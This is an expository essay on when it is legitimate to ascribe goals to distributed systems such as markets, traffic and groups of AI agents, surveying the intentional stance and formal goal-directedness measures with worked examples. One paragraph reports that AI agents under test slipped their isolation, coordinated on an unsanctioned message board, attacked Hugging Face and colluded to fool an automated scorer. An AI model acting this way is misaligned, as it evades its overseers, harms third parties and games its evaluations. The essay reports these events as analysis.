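# When it is legitimate to ascribe goals to a system that has no single optimizer

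## What is claimed when a system without a leader is said to have a goal

Ascribing a goal to a system means claiming that it acts to bring about a certain outcome. People often make such claims about one another, and they also make them about distributed systems, in which many parts interact and none chooses the behaviour of the whole. Commentators say that the market wants cheap labour, and popular biology writers say that evolution wants copies of genes. Someone who runs a large group of AI agents (programs that plan and act over many steps without a person directing each one) may say that the group wants to pass its test.

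People also talk about countries and companies as if they had goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) grants that this approximation is often helpful. Its examples include groups with no hierarchy, such as an improvising jazz ensemble or a school of fish avoiding a predator. A market is an even harder case because its buyers and sellers do not share an objective.

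### Three readings of the same sentence

"The market wants cheap labour" can mean three different things, and two people who disagree about it may simply have different ones in mind.

On the literal reading, the market really has low wages as a goal. According to the philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), this would require states that encode how things are, states that encode how the system would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. Similarly, something in the market, beyond any single employer, would have to encode a preference for low wages.

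The more modest, predictive reading is that treating the market as though it had the goal is a good way to forecast it, whatever the market really is. This is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how people humanise chatbots, stresses that adopting the stance assumes nothing about the real nature of the thing.

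On the shorthand reading, saying that a system has a goal is a short way of stating facts about its parts. In List's example, "Microsoft intends to increase profits" would mean only that its managers, board members or shareholders intend to do so.

| Claim | Literal reading | Predictive reading | Shorthand reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market wants cheap labour | The market itself prefers low wages and acts on the preference | Supposing such a preference helps to forecast where factories will move | Each employer tries to cut its own wage bill |
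| Evolution wants copies of genes | Natural selection itself aims at copies | Supposing such an aim helps to forecast which traits will spread | Gene variants that leave more copies become more common |
| The group of AI agents wants to pass its test | The group has an aim of its own, distinct from any member's | Supposing one shared aim helps to forecast what the agents do together | Each agent tries to pass its own test |

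The shorthand reading can go wrong because what the parts of a system want can differ from where the system as a whole goes. In the labour market, workers want high pay, and employers bid wages up when they compete for the same people, although each of them wants low wages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a political case in which legislators under pressure from constituents vote for a ban that none of them personally favours. An observer would naturally say that the group believes in the ban, although no member does.

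Whether the literal reading is ever true of a group is disputed. List argues that if social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without ascribing agency to them, this gives a provisional reason to think that the agency is real. This argument does not extend to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or to workers on strike, whose joint action List still attributes to the individuals. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, replies that analysing how individuals interact inside groups undermines this defence, and that the real agents are the individuals. But Moen allows that group agency can be a useful fiction. Both sides thus accept that ascribing agency to a group can help predict what it will do, and someone who needs such a prediction can start from the ascription without first settling whether the agency is real.

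### When an ascription is legitimate

Ascribing a goal to a system is legitimate when it lets us make predictions that we could not make as easily from a description without goals, and when those predictions still hold after conditions change. A description without goals, called a device description, only maps inputs to outputs.

Saying that a river wants to reach the sea adds nothing to saying that water runs downhill. The two descriptions are equally short, and both predict that the water will take another route if its channel is blocked. Where their predictions differ, the one based on a goal is wrong. Water in a deep hollow stays there, however close the coast, because it never climbs a bank to descend further on the other side.

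Someone who has never seen a chess program's code can predict that it will not give away its queen for nothing, just by assuming that it plays to win. They could reach the same prediction from the code, but with far more work. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, uses the same idea to define an agent as any entity that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. Describing people this way is useful, according to the paper, because their goals give a more efficient description of what to expect from them next.

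The requirement about changed conditions guards against coincidence. A program that had only memorised winning replies to one opponent would look as purposeful as one that really had the goal of winning, until the opponent tried a new opening. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if researchers infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the mark of agency by default, and behaviour can mislead about what goes on inside. The requirement partly answers this objection, which is serious for the literal reading. For the predictive reading, the objection is a reason to distrust a record of past behaviour and to look at what the system does when someone alters its situation.

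Another worry is that any such standard makes a system's goals depend on who is interpreting it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, raises this objection to Dennett's view, which he expects many people to find too dependent on the interpreter. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept this conclusion. They hold that a measurement of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it models. They use the common example of a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. The same run is consistent with the mouse having the goal of reaching this piece of cheese, reaching any cheese, or ending its hunger.

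Observing a run of a system cannot by itself settle whether the system has a goal. Observers choose which goal to propose. But once they have specified the goal, the system and a rival description, it is a matter of fact whether the goal or the rival forecasts better, and two observers with the same data will get the same answer. Even *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), an essay that mainly concludes that the interesting part of agency is the observer, warns that seeing agency everywhere "yields a poor prediction strategy".

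### What a goal leaves open

Legitimately ascribing a goal to a system does not imply that the system feels anything. In *What is it Like to be a Group Agent?*, List (2016) tentatively argues that corporations, courts and states can be agents and yet lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly uses "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense", to refer to complex behaviour that tends to bring about particular states of affairs.

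Moral responsibility requires more than a goal. A cat stalking a bird has a goal, but nobody blames the cat. The encyclopedia entry does report an argument that links the two. Courts and the public hold tobacco companies literally responsible, which seems to presuppose that the companies literally have intentions. If the argument works, it shows that responsibility requires intentions, but not that everything with a goal is responsible.

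*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) distinguishes legal personhood from legal agency, which is the ability of a legal person to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through intentional or unintentional actions. Newborns have legal personhood but not full legal agency. Because unintentional actions count, a court can decide who owes what to whom without finding that anyone intended the harm.

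### Five tools

An optimizer is a part or process that compares options and selects those that score higher on some standard. A route planner, for example, estimates how long each route to the airport would take and returns the quickest. A market contains many optimizers, because buyers and sellers compare prices, but none of them compares options on behalf of the market.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more strongly preferred outcomes. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents that both care about the number of bicycles in the world; one agent's utility rises with that number, and the other's falls. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every action is equally good, so anything, even a stone, optimizes it perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a model makes no false predictions but also no informative ones.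 They therefore count something as a non-trivial agent only if its policy, its rule for acting on what it observes, differs between at least two settings of its surroundings.

The log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what then happened. Scores are zero or below, and closer to zero is better. Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese at nine junctions out of ten. A forecaster who supposes that it seeks the cheese, and gives the cheeseward turn a probability of 0.9 each time, scores

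9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 ≈ −3.25.

A forecaster who assumes that the mouse turns at random scores 10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.93. Predictions based on the goal score comfortably higher, but predictions based on the device description "turns towards the stronger smell" could score exactly the same as those based on the goal.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For example, arrows run from the position of the cheese to the smell at the junction, from the smell to which way the mouse turns, and from the turn to the meal. Unlike correlations, the arrows have a direction. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, disease causes symptoms, not the other way around.

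An intervention is a change made from outside to one part of a system to see what else changes. An experimenter might pipe the smell of cheese down an empty corridor and watch the mouse over several days. If the mouse keeps running to the smell, the device description was enough. But if it learns to go where the food is, the experimenter could have predicted this correctly from the goal, while the device description would have led to the wrong prediction.

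### What a mistake costs

Someone who wrongly believes that the market wants cheap labour will expect it to respond strategically to a minimum wage, for example by waiting for a better moment or finding another way to keep labour cheap. Individual firms may do both. But if nothing at the level of the market does either, a policy designed to outwit the market is meant to counter a strategy that does not exist.

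Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of language misleads people. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, showed Cornell undergraduates one day's prices for a stock index, with a line of commentary, and asked where the index would close the next day. Some participants read commentary that described the index as an agent, in the style of "the Nasdaq climbed higher". Others read commentary that described it as an object pushed by outside forces, or a plain report. Day-to-day trends in the stock market follow a random walk, so today's direction doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Yet on a seven-point scale, participants who saw a price chart with agent language rated the next day's close 1.51 points higher after a rising day than after a falling one. The gap was 0.55 with object language and 0.42 with plain language.

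The effect is modest, and how it arises is uncertain. It disappeared once Morris and colleagues controlled for what participants thought the commentator expected, so the verb may have worked more by hinting at the speaker's opinion than by changing how participants pictured the market. Either way, it encouraged an expectation that had no basis. Commentators also use such verbs when there is no evidence of a goal. Morris and colleagues found agent language in about four out of ten of 1,454 descriptions of market indices from a CNBC business programme in 2000, and its share rose with the day's gain.

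Overlooking a group's shared goal can be a worse mistake than ascribing one it doesn't have. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks, and had meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents with impossible tasks shared the objective of getting a passing score by fooling the automated scorer, and that some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. An observer who thought of them as 1,200 separate test-takers, each trying to pass, would not have predicted those experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues consider it a key challenge for AI safety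 that simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from any member's.

Four tests help to avoid both mistakes. The prediction test compares how well a stated goal and a device description predict the same behaviour. The consistency test checks whether a single stable ranking of outcomes could explain all the system's choices. The adaptation test checks whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The causal abstraction test checks whether a simple model with one agent gives the same results as a detailed model of all the parts under matching interventions.

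## First step: fix the system, the time span and the goals that will count

Each of the four tests compares predictions about a system. Before running any of them, an investigator has to specify the system, the time span, the goals to consider, and the goal-free description whose predictions those goals must improve on. These choices can change the result. For example, a household thermostat can pass or fail the adaptation test depending on whether its designers count as part of the system.

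Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this holds for every system. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they adopt four properties of an agent, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues: it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. A reference frame is the set of commitments an observer needs to decide whether a system has these properties.

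The boundary depends on the frame because there is often more than one sensible place to draw it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action also depends on the frame. A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because the ball and its operator push it. Whether an analyst finds that an action starts inside a system depends on which variables are in the causal graph, and choosing different variables can change whether the analysis identifies an agent.

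Ascribing a goal to a system requires a frame because any system with outputs can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a further principle. Judging whether a system adjusts also requires a frame. If a program uses a fixed table that lists one action for each situation, its actions change with the situation but the table never changes, so one observer can call the program adaptive and another can deny it.

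More than one frame may be defensible for the same system, but someone with a particular prediction to make usually has a reason to prefer one. For example, the stick belongs in the frame when predicting how far Bohr's person can reach, but not when predicting the person's weight. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples support only this weaker conclusion. They leave open how to choose between frames, and suggest that predictive power, as in Dennett's intentional stance, could be the criterion.

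### Where the system ends

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One of its borderline cases is a thermostat. Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room falls below 20°, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. On a cold evening the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. Since the thermostat doesn't change its policy, it is not an agent by this definition.

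But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, perhaps to switch on when the room is too warm. So the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a training process rewards a program for good results. The program's policy is usually frozen after training, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy for those effects, so the process is the agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

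Widening the boundary like this makes the test easier to pass. Almost any tool will pass if its maker counts as part of the system, because the maker has goals. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, but a plumber who had picked it out would choose a bigger one. The plumber and the rock pass the test together, so it would be a mistake to credit the rock alone with the goal. Someone who wants to know what a rewired thermostat will do tonight should leave its designers out of the system, but include them if the question is how next year's model will work.

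For a distributed system, the observer also has to decide how finely to divide what lies inside the boundary. Kenton and colleagues consider a common design for learning programs, with an actor and a critic. The critic's only objective is to estimate accurately how much reward each action would bring, and the actor's only objective is to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. An analyst who models only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward. A model with two agents is correct, but methods for analysing the incentives of a single agent don't apply to it. A coarser model that treats the whole program as one agent is also accurate, and it shows directly that the program has an incentive to influence the reward.

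### How long to watch

A system that learns slowly will look fixed to someone who watches it only briefly. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that enters the same small grid many times and can learn only from earlier runs. If the experimenter moves the cheese permanently, the mouse will eventually change its route, but it can't respond to a move that lasts a single run. Thermostat designers can't respond within one evening either, so an observer who includes them in the system must watch long enough to see a redesign.

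An observer can sometimes detect a distant goal without watching the system for long. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the goal-directedness score, proves that a system with a high score for a goal about next week must score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow. This holds only if the system affects next week entirely through the features of tomorrow that the observer records. For example, if someone is saving to buy a house in ten years, this month's bank balance will already show it, unless they keep their savings in cash.

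Watching a system only briefly can also mislead because of where the system happens to be. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first actions lead them to spend their time in different places. For example, two cleaning robots might differ only in which way they turn when they leave the charger. If one enters a dirty kitchen and the other an empty hall, after an hour only the first will look as if it is trying to clean anything. Watching several runs from different starting points reduces this risk.

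### Which goals are candidates

If the observer may propose any goal at all, every system has one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding it. Take any policy, and let the history h be everything that has happened so far. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

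The policy earns 1 at every step, and any policy that behaves differently earns less. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. Over 100 steps, the creature scores 100 on the function built from its own twitches, while one that departs from the pattern even once scores at most 99, so the twitching creature is a perfect optimizer by this standard.

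Shah was responding to coherence arguments. According to these arguments, anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility of the possible outcomes) is using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people infer that a very intelligent AI system must be goal-directed. Shah objects that every policy maximises some utility function, so doing so can't be evidence of a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories of actions.

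A constant utility function is empty for a different reason than Shah's function, which fits only one policy. A constant function fits every policy, so even a stone optimizes it. Abel and colleagues point out that researchers who infer goals from behaviour have known since around 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. Rajcic and Søgaard get a similar result by taking the cheese out of the mouse's maze. Every strategy for getting cheese is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it.

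Neither function helps an observer predict the system. Writing down Shah's function requires already knowing what the policy does in every situation, which leaves nothing to predict, and a constant function rules out no behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the argument is technically sound but holds that what matters is whether modelling the system as maximising utility is a good idea. That is the right standard for the predictive reading, but the observer must still decide which goals are worth trying.

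### Three ways to exclude empty goals

One remedy is to allow only simple goals, or at least penalise complicated ones. "It plays to win" is short, but it helps predict a chess program's moves in millions of positions. Shah's function for the same program would have to list a move for every position, so it would be as long as the behaviour it describes. But some empty goals are also very short. A constant function is the simplest of all, and "output 20°" fits the broken thermostat perfectly.

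Kenton and colleagues have two more objections, both to a definition by Orseau and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is an agent if supposing it has a goal makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. When a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that supposing a goal could not shorten it. And because the definition depends only on what a system actually does, the pipe-blocking rock may qualify as an agent.

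Another remedy is to allow only goals about outcomes, not about the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues recommend this because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the observer can propose any utility function over the system's actions. They add that measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. The restriction also fits what we mean when we ascribe a goal to a system, which is that the system acts to bring something about. The restriction excludes the twitching creature's goal of twitching and the broken thermostat's goal of outputting 20°.

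The result depends on which outcomes the observer records. If the system is pursuing something the observer didn't think to measure, its score will be misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a lack of evidence for a goal as evidence that there is none. Recording too much can make the score misleadingly high. A complete record of the air currents in a room would contain a trace of every twitch, so the creature's actions would again count as outcomes.

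The observer can also name the goal before looking at the behaviour. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows why this helps. They took programs that were optimal for reaching a target area in a small simulated grid, and gradually enlarged the area. As the target became easier to hit, the programs' scores for that goal fell, because success was weaker evidence of aiming. But when the researchers searched many possible goals for the one that fitted best, the score stayed high. The programs always went to the nearest target squares, so the search could fit them with a narrower goal that covered only those squares, even though nobody had given them that goal.

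However, the observer may not know which goal to name. MacDermott and colleagues mention an observer who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The observer can then name a family of goals in advance, use some of the data to pick the best one, and test it on the rest.

I would rely mainly on restricting goals to outcomes and naming them in advance, and use simplicity to choose between goals that predict equally well.

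None of these remedies excludes a constant function, which is simple, can be about outcomes, and is easy to name in advance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rules out constant functions by assumption, because it is about agents with some non-trivial goal. An observer who doesn't want to assume this can require every goal to predict better than a rival.

### The rival description

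MacDermott and colleagues use chance as the baseline, giving every available action the same probability. A constant function predicts no better than chance, so it scores zero. They also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the case of a stone that craves cheese may already be covered by this result.

Chance is easy to beat, though, and a description that mentions no goal can beat it by just as much. Suppose an observer checks a working thermostat ten times and finds the heater on whenever the room is below 20° and off otherwise. A forecaster who assumes that the thermostat aims to keep the room at 20°, and is certain of each prediction, gets a log score of 0, compared with about −6.93 for chance. A forecaster who uses only the device description "switches on below 20°" also gets 0.

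The two forecasts differ when someone rewires the heater to cool. In a cold room, an observer using the goal would predict that the thermostat will leave the device off, while one using the device description would correctly predict that the thermostat will switch it on. An observer who had compared the goal only with chance would have had no warning of this failure. Observers should therefore compare the goal with the best device description they can use, which for a chess program excludes working through the full code by hand.

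### A checklist for a city's road traffic

Suppose a planner hears that a city's traffic "wants" to keep total travel time down, and has to decide whether to rely on this. Every morning 100 drivers cross a river. The ring road takes 20 minutes however many cars use it, and the bridge takes one minute for every five cars on it. If the traffic as a whole minimised total travel time, 50 cars would take each route, for a total of

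50 × 10 + 50 × 20 = 1,500 minutes.

The rival description is that cars shift to whichever route is quicker. The bridge is quicker until all 100 cars are on it, so under this description the total would be 100 × 20 = 2,000 minutes. The planner can decide between the two descriptions by counting cars on the bridge. If the planner had instead proposed that the goal was to even out travel times between routes, counting cars could not have distinguished it from the rival description, since shifting to the quicker route has the same effect.

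The planner might also include the city's traffic engineers in the system. They could use a toll to bring the number of cars on the bridge down towards 50, and change the toll if a second bridge opened. The wider system could then pass the test that the drivers alone fail, as with the thermostat and its designers.

| Choice | Drivers only | Drivers and traffic engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | Drivers and their cars | Drivers, their cars, and the engineers who set tolls and signals |
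| Surroundings | Roads, tolls and signals | Roads and the city's budget |
| Time span | Weekday mornings for three months, including a road closure | Five years, including the opening of a second bridge |
| Candidate goal, named in advance | Lowest total travel time | Lowest total travel time |
| Goals excluded | Any goal about the cars' own movements | Any goal about the cars' movements or the toll itself |
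| Rival without a goal | Cars shift to whichever route is quicker | Cars shift to whichever route is quicker, and tolls stay as they are |
| What counts as adapting | After the closure, cars spread out so as to lower the total, even where a driver could save time by switching | After the second bridge opens, the engineers change the tolls in a way that lowers the total |

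## Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism does

The prediction test comes from Dennett's work on the intentional stance. It compares how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well the best available description of its mechanism does. Researchers have since turned the test into formulas.

### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, compares three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the system will work as designed. This is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional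 stance works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

These predictions are often incomplete but still useful. In a typical chess position, only about half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the stance narrows the options without determining the exact move.

The intentional stance gives no reason to ascribe a goal to a lectern, because it adds no predictive power. Dennett admits that the stance seems to work. We can suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit.

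A harder case, which Dennett takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, involves Martians who can predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so don't need the intentional stance. They could foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who didn't see this would be missing a real pattern. Similarly, someone who correctly ascribes a goal to a distributed system can say which changes in its parts won't affect the outcome.

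### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a picture might be made of 900 dots that form black and white bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A rule such as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If someone flips nine dots at random, the rule plus a list of exceptions is still short, because ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots. If each dot has an even chance of being flipped, the rule no longer shortens the description, so the picture has no real pattern by Dennett's test.

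The description with the best log score also gives the shortest record of events, because an efficient code needs about log₂(1/p) bits to record an event to which the description assigned probability p. An event assigned probability 1/2 takes one bit, and an event assigned 1/4 takes two.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal can take vastly less work than predicting it from its mechanism. In the Game of Life, a simulated grid, each cell turns on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell, over and over. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead look for a good move. This is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine.

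Dennett adds that a pattern does not need an orderly process behind it, because order can come from the combined effect of many small details, "as if by a hidden hand". If so, a market's lack of a central optimizer is no objection to ascribing a goal to it on the predictive reading.

The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong less often. Both can get rich, and which rule is better depends on how much money each error loses and how much work each prediction takes. So more than one goal may pass the prediction test.

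### Weighing an agent against a device

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. The observer starts with even odds that the system is an agent, described by what it optimises, or a device, described by how it responds to inputs. The likelihood L of each description is the probability that it gave to everything the system did. Bayes' rule then gives

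P(agent) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device)).

Suppose a robot takes ten steps and can go in any of four directions each time. An observer considers four equally likely goals. For one of them, there is a single best move at each step, and the robot makes it on the first nine steps but not on the tenth.

A forecaster who assumes this goal, but has no idea at first how reliable the robot is, gives the best move a probability of 1/2 at the first step. After one success this rises to 2/3, and by the ninth step it is 9/10. The wrong turn had a probability of 1/11, split between three wrong directions. Multiplying these together gives 1/330. Since the forecaster didn't know which of the four goals the robot had, the agent likelihood is a quarter of this, or 1/1,320. (The other three goals would add a little, which I ignore.)

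The device likelihood depends on how often the robot faces the same context, which Orseau and colleagues define as what the robot has in front of it together with its last move. Suppose it crosses an empty field, heading north until the wrong turn, so that all ten steps have the same context. A forecaster using a device description gives "north" a probability of only 1/4 at first, but raises it with each repetition, to 9/12 by the ninth step. The likelihood is

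3! × 9! × 1! / 13! = 1/2,860 ≈ 0.00035,

and the probability of an agent is about 0.68.

Now suppose every step has a new context. This forecaster can't use what the robot did in front of a wall to predict what it will do in front of a red balloon, so each move gets a probability of 1/4. The device likelihood is (1/4)¹⁰, less than one in a million, and the probability that the robot is an agent rises to about 0.999.

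| | Goal | Device, same context throughout | Device, new context each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to step 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability given to step 2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/4 |
| Probability given to step 9 | 9/10 | 9/12 | 1/4 |
| Probability given to the wrong turn | 1/33 | 1/13 | 1/4 |
| Likelihood | 1/1,320 (after dividing by four) | 1/2,860 | 1/1,048,576 |
| Bits needed to record the ten steps | 10.4 | 11.5 | 20 |
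| Probability of an agent | | 0.68 | 0.999 |

The goal does so much better in the second case because it implies what the robot will do in situations the forecaster has never seen, whereas this kind of device description has to be filled in one context at a time. When every context is new, the device description saves nothing over a plain list of the ten moves, which would take 20 bits.

The figure of 0.68 is weak evidence of a goal, because the device description used to calculate it allowed any mixture of the four directions. A simpler description is that the robot heads in one direction and sometimes slips. In an empty field, this predicts the same moves as the goal of reaching the northern fence, so its likelihood is also 1/1,320 and the probability of an agent drops to 0.5. The figure of 0.999 is more reliable, provided that the best direction keeps changing, for example because the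 robot has to go around obstacles. If the best move were always north, the simpler description would predict the robot's moves equally well here too.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. Reaching each balloon was a candidate goal. They chose the triangle's path themselves and calculated how well each description predicted it. Converted into bits, with fewer being better, their results were:

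| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The method still works when the agent is somewhat incompetent, as the 66-step journey shows. It also works when the goal changes, but only if the forecaster allows for a change. Otherwise, the agent description of the fifth path takes 133 bits, more than the device description takes.

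The formula assumes that one of its two options is right, so it can't reject both. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but a plain list of the 100 moves takes only 200 bits, so both descriptions are worse than chance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that the approach also presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. For instance, the triangle that turned at walls was rated more likely to be a device than an agent when the only goals considered were balloons. Orseau and colleagues point out that one might say it "wants to avoid walls", but they did not include that goal.

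They also consider an ideal forecaster who counts every possible computer program as a device, giving shorter programs more weight. One of these programs takes a goal and works out the best moves. For this forecaster, describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount, the length of that program. Like the Martians, an observer with unlimited computing power would gain little from ascribing goals. The gain is much larger for observers with limited computing power, including everyone who studies a real market or a large group of AI agents.

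### The goal-directedness score

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts than chance does. Suppose an observer proposes that a mouse wants some cheese, and assigns a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. A mouse with this goal might be skilful or clumsy, so the observer needs a model for each level of success. Many policies could reach the same level. The observer picks the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most random one, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single choice, these models have the form

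P(move) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move).

When β is zero, the mouse moves at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the better move. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

score = the average of ln P(move) − ln(1 / number of options).

For a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log score is

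0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the goal-directedness score is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. If the mouse makes several choices, the observer adds up the improvements over chance.

Choosing the best β keeps the result from depending on the arbitrary units of utility. If β were fixed at 1, doubling both utilities would make the same mouse look more goal-directed.

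A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, and that very bad results can be as unlikely to be accidental as very good ones. They suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance. Otherwise, a high score for "the market wants cheap labour" could mean that the market reliably makes labour expensive.

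MacDermott and colleagues simulated a walk along a cliff, on a grid of 40 squares where wind sometimes blew the walker towards the edge. They took a program that played optimally and replaced between 10% and 90% of its decisions with random ones. The program's goal-directedness score fell towards zero as the random share grew, as it should.

Scores for different systems are hard to compare because the maximum rises with the number of choices and the number of options for each. The robot takes ten steps with four options each, so its maximum is 10 × ln 4 ≈ 13.9. If all wrong moves are equally bad, it scores about 9.5 both in the empty field and when every context is new. The goal-directedness score compares a goal only with chance, so it can't distinguish these two cases, although the comparison between agent and device did.

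The score also requires the observer to know what other policies would have achieved, which a record of behaviour alone doesn't show. Finding out usually means being able to try those policies, which is easy on a simulated grid but rarely possible in an economy.

### Ascribing beliefs together with a goal

A goal alone can give the wrong prediction if the system is mistaken about its situation. Suppose someone pipes the smell of cheese to the wrong end of a corridor, and a hungry mouse follows it every time. If the score is negative for behaviour that works against a goal, the mouse gets the lowest possible score for wanting cheese. To predict it correctly, the observer must also ascribe a false belief about where the cheese is.

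In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) look for beliefs about the world in a system's internal states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which a decision-maker tries to collect as much reward as possible with incomplete information about the state of the world. To interpret a system as solving one, an observer must match each internal state with a set of probabilities about the world. When new information changes the internal state, the probabilities must change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the system must always take the best action given those probabilities.

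A machine could open an awning whenever a counter is above zero, with the counter going up by one on each wet day and down by one on each dry day. If two days in three are wet in the rainy season and one in three in the dry season, each wet day doubles the odds that it is the rainy season and each dry day halves them. If the odds start even and the count starts at zero, a count of 3 means the odds are 8 to 1 that it is the rainy season. An observer can therefore say that the machine believes it is probably the rainy season and wants the awning open if so.

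This interpretation would be consistent even if the machine stood in a desert, because Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs fit together, not that they be true. But their method requires full knowledge of the system's internal workings, which they admit is a strong assumption. It also excludes systems that follow Bayes' rule only approximately, as most real ones probably do.

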